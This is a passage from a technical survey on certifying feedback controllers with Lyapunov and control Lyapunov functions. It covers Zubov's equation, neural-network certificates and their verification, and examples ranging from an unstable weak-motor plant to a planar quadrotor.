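Messina and colleagues show that if f is continuous and the policy is bounded on bounded sets, a closed loop tolerates small measurement errors and disturbances exactly when it has a continuous Lyapunov function V. The loop that got stuck at 1.001 has no such function because it moves states just above 1 to 1, so V would have to drop by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance.

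Kellett and Teel's V gives a better policy. For a fixed λ between 1/e and 1, the policy applies at each state x any permitted input u for which V(f(x, u)) ≤ λV(x). The policy may be discontinuous, but the closed loop is robust because V is continuous. Every plant that meets the theorem's assumptions therefore has a robust policy. The three-step controller of Allan and Rawlings is also robust, even though its cost is discontinuous, because one step takes every state into a region where the cost has no jumps.

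How much sensor error a policy tolerates depends on the sampling interval, as it did on the circles. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues observe in *Hybrid MPC* that for sampled continuous plants that must avoid an obstacle or settle at one of several separate targets, the tolerance necessarily goes to zero as the sampling interval does.

A network trained for V and one trained for the policy therefore face different limits. A tanh network can approximate a smooth V, and by the estimate above, an error of ε spoils the decrease only where V is small, so a separate argument has to cover that neighbourhood of the origin. A ReLU network also works for V, since the decrease condition contains no derivatives and kinks in V do not matter.

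The policy network may need an output that jumps, such as a choice among a few inputs. The controller can instead do without a policy network and search for the input that minimises V(f(x, u)), but it must then solve an optimisation problem at every step. The minimiser can jump even if V and f are smooth, as it does at the top of a circle, where u = 1 and u = −1 are equally good.

A discontinuous policy also requires a stronger certificate, because strict decrease alone may not bring the state to the origin. Let x⁺ = x/2 for |x| ≤ 1, x⁺ = (x + 1)/2 for x > 1, and x⁺ = (x − 1)/2 for x < −1. The function |x| decreases at every step from every nonzero state, but a trajectory starting at 2 passes through 1.5 and 1.25 and converges to 1 rather than the origin. A verifier therefore has to prove a decrease with a margin, V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − W(x), where W is continuous and positive away from the origin.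 If the plant, the policy and V are continuous, strict decrease provides such a margin on every bounded region.

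## An unstable system with a weak motor: the largest region any certificate can cover

Real motors have limits, and a limit on the input can put some states beyond the reach of every controller. The simplest example is the unstable plant

x' = x + u, |u| ≤ 1.

With the motor off, the state moves away from zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero. At x = 1 the strongest inward push, u = −1, only holds the state still, and above 1 the state grows under every permitted input. By symmetry, the same limit applies at −1. From any start between −1 and 1, full force toward zero brings the state to zero. If the start x₀ is between 0 and 1, the state under u = −1 is 1 − (1 − x₀)e^t, which reaches zero after −ln(1 − x₀) time units.

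The controllable region, the set of states that some input signal steers to the origin, is therefore the open interval from −1 to 1. No certified region for this plant can extend past this interval, however the controller was designed or trained.

A learned policy can easily fall short of that limit. Designers often enforce an input bound by ending the network with tanh, whose values stay strictly between −1 and 1. Such a policy is slightly too weak to hold the state at x = 1, so the state moves outward from there and, by continuity, from slightly smaller starting points. Under u = −tanh(2x), the state converges to the origin only from |x| < 0.9575, and under u = −tanh(5x), only from |x| < 0.9999. Under the policy −2x clipped to [−1, 1], it converges from every |x| < 1.

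### A cost that becomes infinite at the edge

With more state variables, the edge of the controllable region is rarely obvious. Vladimir Zubov found an equation whose solution gives the region of attraction of a closed loop, and Camilli, Grüne and Wirth extended it to plants with a free input in *Control Lyapunov Functions and Zubov's Method*. Like the proof of Sontag's theorem, their method starts from the least total cost V of reaching the origin.

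Let the running cost be |x|. Full force toward the origin is then best, because it makes |x| as small as possible at every later time. Under it a positive state falls at speed 1 − x, so

V(x₀) = ∫₀^x₀ x/(1 − x) dx = −x₀ − ln(1 − x₀),

and for both signs V(x) = −|x| − ln(1 − |x|). No input can make V fall faster than the running cost, and the best input makes it fall at exactly that rate. Hence

min over |u| ≤ 1 of [(dV/dx)(x + u) + |x|] = 0.

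For positive x, dV/dx = x/(1 − x) is positive, so the minimum is at u = −1, and x(x − 1)/(1 − x) + x is zero, as required.

V is infinite outside the interval, which makes it awkward to handle numerically. The function W = 1 − e^(−V) maps V to the range from 0 to 1, with W = 1 where V is infinite. For this plant, W = 1 − (1 − |x|)e^|x| inside the interval.

| Start x | Time to reach 0 | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
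| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.193 | 0.176 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 0.973 |
| 1 or more | never | ∞ | 1 |

Since dW/dx = (1 − W)dV/dx, multiplying the equation for V by 1 − W gives an equation for W. For a general plant with running cost g it is Zubov's equation,

min over u of [∇W(x)·f(x, u) + (1 − W(x))g(x, u)] = 0.

The equation also holds outside the controllable region, where W is constant and both terms vanish, so an engineer can pose it on any box of states without knowing the region in advance. Camilli and colleagues proved that, under conditions on f and g, W is the only bounded solution with W(0) = 0, and that W is below 1 on the controllable region and equals 1 everywhere else, including the boundary.

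Their theorem requires, for example, that the running cost g be at least as large as the speed |f| far from the origin. The cost |x| narrowly fails this condition, but 3|x| meets it and only triples V. When the input is unbounded, g usually has to penalize it. Camilli and colleagues give the example x' = (x − 1)(u + 1) + 1, which can reach the origin from every x < 1 and from no other start. If the running cost is |x|, travelling from x₀ to zero at constant speed α costs x₀²/(2α), and α can be arbitrarily large. The least cost is then zero from every start between 0 and 1, so W jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is not a CLF. Adding |u| to the running cost fixes this.

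V can also stay bounded when it should grow to infinity. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) gives the example x' = −x − x⁵, which converges from every state. With running cost x², the total cost is ½arctan(x²). It never exceeds π/4, because distant states move inward so fast that they add almost nothing to the cost.

### Corners and holes

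The slope of W is close to e, about 2.72, just inside x = 1 and zero just outside it. W therefore has a corner at x = 1 and no derivative there, so Zubov's equation can't be applied directly. Camilli and colleagues use the theory of viscosity solutions, which replaces the slope at a corner with the slopes of smooth functions that touch W at that state. The minimum in the equation must be at least zero for functions that touch from above and at most zero for functions that touch from below. At x = 1, the functions touching from above have slopes p between 0 and e, and the minimum of p(1 + u) is zero, at u = −1. No smooth function touches from below, so W satisfies the equation at x = 1 in the viscosity sense.

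Corners can also appear inside the region. Suppose a boat must reach a harbour across water that is still except for one whirlpool, and within some circle the inward current is faster than the boat's top speed. If the boat starts directly behind the whirlpool, as seen from the harbour, the best routes to the left and right of it are equally good. W has a ridge there, like the one at the tops of Artstein's circles.

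The controllable region in this example is the water outside the trap, so it has a hole. Camilli and colleagues point out that the region of attraction of an asymptotically stable closed loop is always a smoothly deformed copy of the whole space, but a controllable region need not be. Because of the hole, no Lipschitz policy can steer the boat to the origin from every controllable position. A tanh network W also cannot certify any region that surrounds the whirlpool, because Artstein's construction would turn W into a continuous policy.

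### Training on the equation

Physics-informed training adjusts a network until it nearly satisfies a given differential equation. For the weak motor, the minimum over u has a simple form, and the residual (the amount by which W misses Zubov's equation) is

r(x) = x·dW/dx − |dW/dx| + (1 − W)|x|.

Training lowers the average of r² over many randomly chosen states. A small residual alone proves little, because the constant W = 1 has zero residual everywhere. The function W = 1 − e^|x|/(1 + |x|) also has zero residual everywhere. It is zero at the origin and negative elsewhere, and it corresponds to always pushing outward. The uniqueness theorem excludes it because it is unbounded on the whole line, but it is bounded on a training box. (This function and the residual come from a direct calculation.) Training therefore needs extra information, such as known values of W or a network that can output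 only numbers between 0 and 1.

Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, supply known values. Their plants are affine in the input, the input has no bound, and the running cost is quadratic in state and input. Pontryagin's maximum principle gives equations that a cheapest path must satisfy, and solving them numerically yields V at the start of the path. The main test plant was a Van der Pol oscillator with time reversed,

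x₁' = −x₂, x₂' = x₁ + (1 + u)(x₁² − 1)x₂.

The solver succeeded from 1,254 of 3,000 random starts with coordinates between −4 and 4 (a figure caption gives 1,524). The network, with two hidden layers of 30 units, learned W = tanh(0.1V) from the resulting values and from the residual at 300,000 states in a box twice as wide. In another comparison, on a box reaching to ±18, a network trained only on the path data failed to extrapolate, but adding the residual gave a much larger verified region.

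### From W to a controller and a proof

The input that attains the minimum in the equation is a policy. With a cost of Ru² on a single input and W = 1 − e^(−V), it is

u = −(∇W·g)/(2R(1 − W)),

where g is now the vector that multiplies the input in the plant. Near the edge 1 − W is small, so the division magnifies the network's errors. Sontag's universal formula, with W as the CLF, avoids the division. In the one start that Liu and colleagues plot, it accumulated a higher cost than the minimising policy.

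Neither formula respects a bound on the input. Lin and Sontag published a universal formula in 1991 that does. For |u| ≤ 1 and one input it reads

k = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/(b(1 + √(1 + b²))),

with k = 0 where b = 0. Here a and b are, as before, the rate of change of V without input and the effect of one unit of input. The result stays below 1 in size wherever a < |b|, which is also exactly the condition for some permitted input to make V fall. For the weak motor and V = x²/2, a = x² and b = x, so the condition is |x| < 1. The policy becomes −(1 + √2)x/(1 + √(1 + x²)), which reaches −1 precisely at x = 1. It is smooth and covers the whole controllable region.

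A trained W satisfies Zubov's equation only approximately, with some residual r. For the weak motor, the best input changes W at the rate r − (1 − W)|x|, so W falls wherever r is below (1 − W)|x|. That threshold is 0.41 at x = 0.5 but only 0.027 at x = 0.99 and 0.01 at x = 0.01. If W is close to the true solution and r never exceeds 0.03, W falls for x between about 0.031 and 0.988. The training loss bounds only the average residual, so a verifier has to check that r < (1 − W)|x| over the whole region. The neighbourhood of the origin needs a separate argument because the threshold tends to zero there.

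Near the origin, Liu and colleagues use linear control theory. A quadratic function V_P, computed from the linearised plant, can be verified to be a CLF on some ellipse. They find a level c₁ such that every state with W ≤ c₁ lies in that ellipse. Then they look for the largest c₂ such that, wherever W lies between c₁ and c₂ and the input has no effect on W, W decreases by itself. The solver dReal either proves such a statement or returns a counterexample to a slightly stricter version of it, so a counterexample does not always refute the original statement. For the reversed oscillator, c₂ was 0.8334, and the level verified with the policy from the minimisation was 0.8317.

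Liu and colleagues compared their results with a published rational CLF and with sum-of-squares methods, which search for a polynomial V and prove the inequalities by writing polynomials as sums of squares. They report no areas, but in the plots the network's region is clearly the largest. The quadratic function's region is about as large as the rational CLF's and larger than that of a sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial.

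None of these regions is close to the largest possible one, though, because the controllable region is the whole plane. Under the policy u = −x₁², half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate −(x₁² − 1)²x₂², and LaSalle's principle then gives convergence to the origin from every state. The comparison therefore ranks the methods but doesn't measure how much of the controllable region each one covers.

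Quadratic functions did even better on other plants. For a chain of six masses, with twelve state variables, the solver Z3 proved within a second that a quadratic function is a CLF on the whole space. It proved the same for a pendulum with unlimited torque in 10 milliseconds. Earlier work on the pendulum had used a trained network with 1,545 parameters to get a local CLF.

Later work adds bounds on the input. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) verifies the condition a < |b|, scaled to the input limit, together with a condition that keeps the state out of an unsafe set. The functions are explicit formulas rather than neural networks. On both test systems, a two-dimensional example and a power converter with three state variables, the plotted region is larger than the best sum-of-squares result. *Towards Learning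 and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (2025) includes the obstacles directly in Zubov's equation and verifies the learned solution.

*Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains* (Serry, Sivaranjani and Liu, 2026) treats bounded inputs in discrete time. It takes the smallest cost that any input sequence can achieve at each future step and adds these up. Different steps may use different sequences, so the sum is easier to estimate than the least total cost of a single sequence. The sum is finite exactly on the controllable region, but it is a CLF only under extra conditions. In examples with two and three state variables, the learned W passed a check on a grid of states up to a level of about 0.97, but the check was not a formal proof.

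Serry and colleagues take a level so close to 1 as a sign that the estimate nearly fills the region. In the weak motor example, however, how much of the region a given level covers depends on the scale of the running cost. The set W ≤ 0.97 reaches |x| = 0.989 when the cost is |x| but only 0.87 when it is 3|x|.

### The cost of dimension

A grid with 100 values per coordinate has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. A network can be trained on random states instead of a grid, but this also becomes harder as the dimension grows, because the region fills a smaller share of any box around it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained bounded controllers together with a W for them. For a cart with a pole, which has four state variables, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box. They therefore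 drew half of the training states from inside the current estimate of the region and half from states where W was close to 1. When they sampled uniformly instead, no run produced a controller that passed even a test in simulation.

The cart's region was about 330 times as large as the best earlier result, from a discrete-time method. The proof took 21 hours, compared with about 4 seconds for plants with two state variables. It shows only that paths enter a small set around the origin, which is weaker than convergence to the origin. For plants with six and twelve state variables, Li and colleagues had no proof of convergence and relied on searches for counterexamples or on simulated paths.

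The size of the network is not the obstacle in principle. In the 2026 paper, Liu studies closed loops with candidate Lyapunov functions of the form V₀(x)·e^(N(x) − N(0)), where V₀ is a Lyapunov function already verified near the origin and N is a tanh network. Under a condition on the dynamics near the origin, every such candidate decreases along trajectories there, whatever the weights. For any closed and bounded part of the region of attraction, some choice of N gives a Lyapunov function on that part, but the theorem does not bound the size of N. Liu formally verified regions for two planar systems but only tested samples for a system with ten state variables. The samples were about a million states drawn from a box reaching to ±40, about as dense as a grid with four values per coordinate, and all those inside the region passed.

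Structure can greatly reduce the number of stored values. For ten independent copies of the weak motor, the least total cost is the sum of ten functions of one variable each, so 1,000 stored values replace 10²⁰. Grüne, Sperl and Mysliwitz have studied networks for such separable CLFs, in which V is a sum of functions of a few variables each.

Separability can survive some coupling. Liu's ten-dimensional system, which Grüne introduced, consists of five stable pairs of variables linked by weak quadratic terms. A direct calculation with V = ½|x|² gives

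V' = −|x|² − 0.1x₁x₉² − 0.1x₃x₁² + 0.1x₅x₇² + 0.1x₁₀x₂².

Each coupling term is smaller than one of the squares in |x|² as long as its other factor is below 10 in absolute value. Checks that involve two variables at a time therefore prove convergence from the ball of radius 10. This region is smaller than Liu's sampled set, which reaches on average halfway to the walls of the box, where the largest coordinate is 20.

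Writing V as a sum of functions of single variables often fails for mechanical systems. For the forced oscillator, a smooth function of the displacement plus a smooth function of the velocity fails for the same reason the sum of squares failed for the rod, because V' is zero whenever the velocity is zero, whatever the force. Each displacement has to appear in a term with its velocity, or the coordinates have to change. The V that worked for the oscillator, (x₂ + x₁/2)² + (5/4)x₁², is separable in the coordinates x₁ and x₂ + x₁/2.

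## An inverted pendulum: training a controller and its certificate together

A search for V has to fix the form of the candidates in advance, and a form that is too narrow can rule out success even when the closed loop is stable. Polynomials are the traditional choice because sum-of-squares programs can search for them automatically. In 2011 Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstić and Pablo Parrilo showed that this choice can fail for a very simple system,

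x' = −x + xy, y' = −y.

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that every path converges to the origin. With s = x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1,

V' = −2(y² − sy + s),

and the bracket is positive away from the origin because s² < 4s whenever s > 0.

No polynomial can replace the logarithm. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) gives a short proof that also rules out ratios of polynomials. The solution of the system is x(t) = x₀e^(−t)e^(y₀(1−e^(−t))), y(t) = y₀e^(−t), so a path that starts at (k, 2k) with k > 1 passes through (e^(2(k−1)), 2) after time ln k. As k grows, a polynomial V grows polynomially at the starting points but exponentially at the later ones. For large k, V therefore increases between the two points, so it is not a Lyapunov function.

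The trouble comes from states far from the origin. From (10, 10), for example, x rises to 8,103 before it returns. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a theorem by Matthew Peet that polynomial systems that converge exponentially near the origin have polynomial Lyapunov functions on closed and bounded sets. For this system, a direct calculation shows that even x² + cy² decreases throughout the ellipse x² + cy² < 6.75c. The ellipse reaches up to y = 2.6, and we can make it as wide as we like by choosing a large c.

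Certificates for learned controllers cover bounded regions, so the counterexample is a weaker argument for networks than it may seem. The practical difficulties of polynomial certificates are a stronger argument. The polynomial may need a high degree, the sum-of-squares programs grow quickly with the degree and the number of state variables, and a plant whose dynamics contain sines must first be approximated by a polynomial one.

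### What approximation theorems promise

A large enough tanh network can approximate any continuously differentiable function and its gradient as closely as desired on a closed and bounded set. So if a closed loop has a Lyapunov function, some network closely approximates that function. The approximation theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network, or that the network will satisfy the Lyapunov conditions near the origin.

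As in discrete time, an approximation error can prevent the decrease near the origin. The damped spring's V decreases at the rate |x|², and its state moves at a speed of at most 1.62|x|. If a network's gradient is off by up to ε, the network is guaranteed to decrease only where |x| > 1.62ε. With ε = 0.01, the guarantee fails in a ball of radius 0.016. A better approximation shrinks the ball but does not remove it, and *Lyapunov-Net* excludes such a ball from its approximation theorem. Liu's product form V₀(x)·e^(N(x) − N(0)), from the previous section, avoids the problem because the error shrinks along with V₀.

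For some systems no tanh network can satisfy the conditions all the way to the origin. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, give an example whose equations are cubic polynomials with integer coefficients. In polar coordinates it reads

r' = r³(5 cos 2θ − 1), θ' = r².

The state circles the origin. Its distance from the origin grows 34-fold each time it passes the x-axis and shrinks by a larger factor each time it passes the y-axis. The function H = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) compensates for these changes and falls at the rate 2r²H, so every path converges to the origin, although H has no second derivative there.

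Tanh networks are analytic, which means that a power series represents them near every point. Near the origin, the lowest-degree terms of such a V dominate. They form a polynomial P of some degree 2N, which Liu and Fitzsimmons show to be positive away from the origin. Write p(θ) for its values on the unit circle and g = p'/(2Np). If V decreases, then

w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g ≥ 0.

The average of w is 1, so the part of w that oscillates at the frequency of cos 2θ has amplitude at most 2. For g, that amplitude is below 2 whatever the degree of P. Together they would have to produce an amplitude of 5, which is impossible. Liu and Fitzsimmons also checked the main result in the proof language Lean. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gave an earlier example, of degree seven.

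A ReLU network can succeed here. The function √H falls at the rate r²√H and doubles when r doubles. A piecewise-linear function that agrees with √H on sufficiently many rays from the origin has nearly the same slopes, so it decreases too, right up to the origin. (This follows from a direct calculation.)

### The learner and the falsifier

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020; first presented in 2019) combined training with proof. A learner adjusts a controller and a candidate V together, and a falsifier searches for states where V fails. The main test plant was the motor-driven rod, which engineers call the inverted pendulum, now with a little friction.

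V is a tanh network. The controller is almost always linear, and training starts from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear policy that minimises a quadratic cost for the linearised plant. From random initial values, the learner rarely found a good controller. The loss is the average over sampled states of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V'(x)),

plus V(0)². Every true Lyapunov function has zero loss, but so does the useless function V = 0.

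The falsifier rules out V = 0, along with candidates that fail only between the samples. It looks for a state in the chosen domain with

|x|² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V'(x) ≥ 0).

Chang and colleagues pass this condition to dReal, the solver that Liu and colleagues also used. dReal's counterexamples are exact only to within a tolerance δ, so it may return a state where V' is negative but above −δ. These false counterexamples are harmless because the learner adds them to the training set and continues. The loop ends when dReal proves that no counterexample remains.

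The certified region is then the largest sublevel set of V inside the domain. To enlarge it, Chang and colleagues add a term to the loss that controls how fast V rises with distance from the origin.

For the pendulum, training took 25.5 seconds and the solver took 0.6 seconds. The learned V satisfied the conditions out to |x| = 6, with the angle in radians. The sum-of-squares region was an ellipse with diameters 1.75 and 1.2. Chang and colleagues report that this sum-of-squares function passed the solver's complete check, and that many simulated paths left its region. The two statements cannot both hold for the same closed loop and the same sublevel set, so the comparison needs caution.

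They also applied the method to a vehicle following a circular path, a ducted fan with six state variables, and a two-link robot with four. For the fan and the robot, they slightly relaxed the conditions at the end to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Yang, Dai and colleagues later wrote in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) that the method "suffered beyond 2 dimensions", and cited reports of errors and of problems reproducing its results.

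### The ball around the origin

The condition |x|² ≥ ε excludes a ball around the origin from the search. Without it, the loop might never end, because V and V' both approach zero at the origin and every candidate is within δ of a violation there. If V' = −|x|², as for the spring, and δ = 0.01, every state with |x| ≤ 0.1 is within δ of a violation. Many violations near the origin are also real, because the lowest point of a trained tanh network rarely lies exactly at the origin. If the gradient of V at the origin is not zero, V rises along some nearby paths.

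For the pendulum, ε was 0.04, so the ball had radius 0.2. Chang and colleagues describe disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant, but a tilt of 0.2 radians is more than 11 degrees. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) calls the ball an "overlooked region".

A verifier that skips a ball around the origin can miss a failure inside it. Under the policy u = −10x, the plant x' = x + u³ settles at about 0.032 or −0.032 instead of the origin. But the function x² decreases wherever |x| > 0.032, so a verifier that skips a ball of radius 0.2 accepts x² as a Lyapunov function.

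The certificate guarantees only that the path ends up in the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the ball, provided that this set lies within the checked domain. The path may not stay in the ball itself, because V can increase there and the path can leave again. For V = x₁² + 100x₂² and a ball of radius 0.2, the sublevel set extends a distance of 2 from the origin along the x₁-axis.

Linearization can often fill the gap. If the linearised closed loop is stable, the system has a quadratic Lyapunov function near the origin, as *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* notes for the system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y. For the frictionless rod under u = −3φ − 2φ', the linearised loop is φ'' = −2φ − 2φ'. Solving for a quadratic function that falls at the rate |x|² along its paths gives

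V_P = (5/4)φ² + ½φφ' + (3/8)φ'².

The true rod has an extra term sin φ − φ, which is at most |φ|³/6 in size. Including it gives

V_P' ≤ −|x|² + 0.151|x|⁴,

which is negative for 0 < |x| < 2.57. The largest sublevel set of V_P inside that ball contains every state within 1.2 of the origin. So if a network's V proves that each path enters the ball of radius 0.2 at least once, V_P proves that it then converges to the upright position.

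This repair requires a policy that holds the plant exactly at the origin, an explicit bound on the difference between the closed loop and its linearization, and a stable linearization. Liu and Fitzsimmons' cubic system fails the last requirement because its linearization is zero.

### A strong motor and a weak one

The early pendulum results also relied on a very strong motor. Yang and colleagues point out that Chang and colleagues, and two later groups, allowed torques of up to 8.15 mgl, where mgl is the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal rod. With so much torque, a certificate by hand is easy. In the units of the frictionless rod, the limit is |u| ≤ 8.15. The policy u = −3φ − 2φ' respects it throughout the sublevel set

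2φ² + 2φφ' + φ'² ≤ 13.2,

and the function on the left, the CLF that Sontag's trial and error produced, decreases everywhere in that set except at the origin. The set includes a rod at rest at any tilt up to 147 degrees.

Yang and colleagues limit the torque to mgl/3 and use a different formulation of the certified region. At this limit, the motor can hold the rod at rest only up to a tilt of 19.5 degrees. If the rod starts at rest at a larger tilt, it falls at first whatever the controller does. A certified region for the strong motor is therefore little evidence of how a method would perform with the weak one.

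### Networks that are positive by construction

The loss of Chang and colleagues has to teach the network every Lyapunov condition. *Lyapunov-Net* builds all of them except the decrease into the formula,

V(x) = |N(x) − N(0)| + α|x|,

where N is any network and α a small positive constant. Whatever the weights, V is zero at the origin and at least α|x| elsewhere, so training and verification need to deal only with the decrease.

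Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compare several such constructions in discrete time. The most successful is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet,

V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|².

Here G is a network that scales every distance by a factor between two chosen constants μ and ν, so V lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|². Another construction uses input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input.

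The controller is a ReLU network with 177 parameters. It first learns to imitate an LQR policy, then V is trained for that controller, and finally both are trained together. During training, a fast gradient search finds counterexamples. A mixed-integer program then attempts the proof.

Such a program optimises over continuous variables and variables that can only be 0 or 1. It represents the network exactly by using a 0–1 variable for each ReLU unit that could be either on or off. The program divides the domain into boxes and maximises V(x⁺) − V(x) over each. It replaces the plant's nonlinear equations with linear upper and lower bounds, so the computed maximum may be too high but never too low. If this maximum is negative, V decreases throughout the box.

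After certifying the training domain, Ledesma Martin and Pauli check successive rings around it without retraining, until a check fails. The table gives the areas of the certified sublevel sets, averaged over five training runs. In the path-tracking task, a vehicle follows a circle at constant speed.

| Form of V | Pendulum, training domain | Pendulum, expanded | Path tracking, training domain | Path tracking, expanded |
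|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Input-convex network | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Unstructured ReLU network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

On the pendulum, the PLNet passed verification on the first attempt in all five runs, while the unstructured network needed 5.4 attempts on average. On path tracking, a plain quadratic function gave by far the largest expanded region.

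The PLNet's advantage seems to come partly from the shape of its sublevel sets. In a separate test with μ = 0.5, Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied ν from 1 to 16. The smallest value, which restricts V the most, gave the largest region for both plants. A small ratio ν/μ keeps the sublevel sets round, and a round set fills a square domain better than a long, thin one.

The pendulum areas also overstate the range of physical situations. The training domain allows angles up to 12 radians, almost two full turns in each direction, and the expanded domains reach about 28 radians on average. In the model, an upright rod that has turned once is in a different state from one that has not, so the controller has to unwind the turns. The torque limit is 6 newton-metres, again 8.15 mgl.

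The proof concerns a model that advances in Euler steps of 0.05 seconds, and it omits a neighbourhood of the origin. Ledesma Martin and Pauli say that it does not establish asymptotic stability. However, the PLNet's bounds, μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, ensure that the smallest sublevel set containing a ball of radius r around the origin extends no farther than 4r from it. In discrete time, a single step can also carry the state out of the ball, so a bound on the final error must allow for that step.

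### Checking a ReLU function piece by piece

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of a ReLU V more directly. The program lists all the flat-sided pieces of the domain on which V is affine. It starts with one piece and crosses its sides to find the neighbours, and it divides each piece further according to the units of the next layer. Different processors can work on different pieces without communicating.

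On a single piece, V takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive on the whole piece. The gradient of V there is a constant vector g, so V' = g·F(x), and the closed loop F is the only nonlinear part. Hyperlyve bounds this expression from above and splits the piece where the bound is too loose. If the bound is negative on each piece, edges included, V also decreases at the creases, because F is continuous and a path starting on a crease either stays on it or enters an adjoining piece.

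If V fails, the program returns a counterexample from each faulty piece, and the learner adds these to its training set, as in the method of Chang and colleagues. For an early candidate for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, the program found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

The excluded region is a box that extends only 10⁻⁶ from the origin in each coordinate. Yarbrough and colleagues put the comparable distance at about 10⁻⁴ to 0.1 for the three methods they compare with. The constant gradient helps because g·F(x) shrinks in proportion to |x|, whereas the V' of a smooth V typically shrinks like |x|², which is a million times smaller than |x| at a distance of 10⁻⁶.

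Yarbrough and colleagues leave this hole open, but linearization could close it. Close to the origin, every piece is a cone and F(x) is nearly Ax, where A is the matrix of the linearized loop. If g·Ax is negative along each edge of each cone, it is negative throughout the cones, and a bound on the remainder F(x) − Ax extends the result to F in a small ball.

Their tests include the system without a polynomial Lyapunov function. Hyperlyve trained and certified a V for it on the square where |x| and |y| are at most 10 in 8.3 seconds, using 73 pieces. As with the spring, the proof of convergence covers only a sublevel set inside the square, because the path from (10, 10) leaves the square immediately. By the explicit solution, paths from at most 65% of the square stay inside it, so no V checked only on the square could certify more than that. Yarbrough and colleagues nevertheless describe the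 whole square as certified and count its size as an advantage over methods that certify a region of attraction.

For an inverted pendulum with a small tanh controller, Hyperlyve took 11 seconds, compared with 318 to 703 seconds for the other three methods. It took 77 seconds for an epidemic model with ten state variables, and 53 minutes for a two-link robot arm with four state variables and a controller of four layers of 64 units. Most of the 53 minutes went into training and rejected candidates, since checking a valid V for the arm took 143 seconds. Two leading general-purpose network verifiers reached the one-hour limit on the same check without an answer.

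Hyperlyve does not train controllers, so all of these controllers were fixed in advance. Its running time also depends on the number of pieces, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere is co-NP-complete. A single state is enough to refute a bad candidate, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can confirm every good one in time polynomial in the network's size.

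## A quadrotor: certifying network controllers in six and more dimensions

Seen from the side, a quadrotor is a bar with a rotor at each end. This planar model has six state variables: the horizontal position x, the height y, the tilt θ and their rates of change. The inputs are the thrusts u₁ and u₂ of the two rotors. With mass m, arm length l and moment of inertia I,

x'' = −(u₁ + u₂) sin θ / m, y'' = (u₁ + u₂) cos θ / m − g, θ'' = l(u₁ − u₂)/I.

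In the target state the craft hovers level, and each rotor carries half the weight. Like the shopping cart, the craft cannot push itself sideways, but it can tilt. Near hover, a tilt θ accelerates it sideways at about −gθ. A linear policy can therefore stabilize hover, so a ReLU network can too. Certifying the network is difficult because the proof has to cover a six-dimensional region.

In a harder version of the problem, the controller receives only the distances to the ground along six laser rays instead of the state. The rays are spread over 27 degrees to either side of the craft's downward axis. The craft has to hold a height of one metre, and its horizontal position no longer matters, which leaves four variables. When the craft is level at the right height, both outer rays are 1.12 metres long. If it tilts by 0.1 radians at the same height, one is 1.07 metres and the other 1.19. One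 set of readings thus determines the height and tilt but not the speeds.

Yang and colleagues add an observer, a network N that helps to maintain an estimate x̂ of the state. If z is the sensor reading and h(x̂) is the reading that the estimated state would produce, the estimate changes by

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + N(x̂, z − h(x̂)) − N(x̂, 0).

When the estimate is correct, z equals h(x̂), the two network terms cancel, and the estimate stays correct. The closed loop has eight state variables, the craft's four states and the four estimation errors, and a certificate must show that all eight converge to zero.

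### Mixed-integer proofs and a missed region

The first proofs in six dimensions used mixed-integer programs, which can find the exact maximum of a piecewise-linear function. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) made the closed loop piecewise-linear by replacing the plant with a network trained to imitate it. Their proof therefore applies to that network, not to the original equations. For the planar quadrotor, training with the solver took a day. They simulated the original equations from 10,000 random states. The network controller brought the craft to hover from 9,996 of them, and an LQR policy did so from 8,078. Many of the LQR failures occurred because the policy commanded more thrust than the rotors could deliver.

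Dai and colleagues also trained a controller for a quadrotor in three-dimensional space, with twelve state variables. Training took three days. A more accurate network model of the quadrotor's dynamics would have been too large for the solver, whose worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of network units. In simulations with the original equations, V rose along some flights, although the quadrotor still reached hover.

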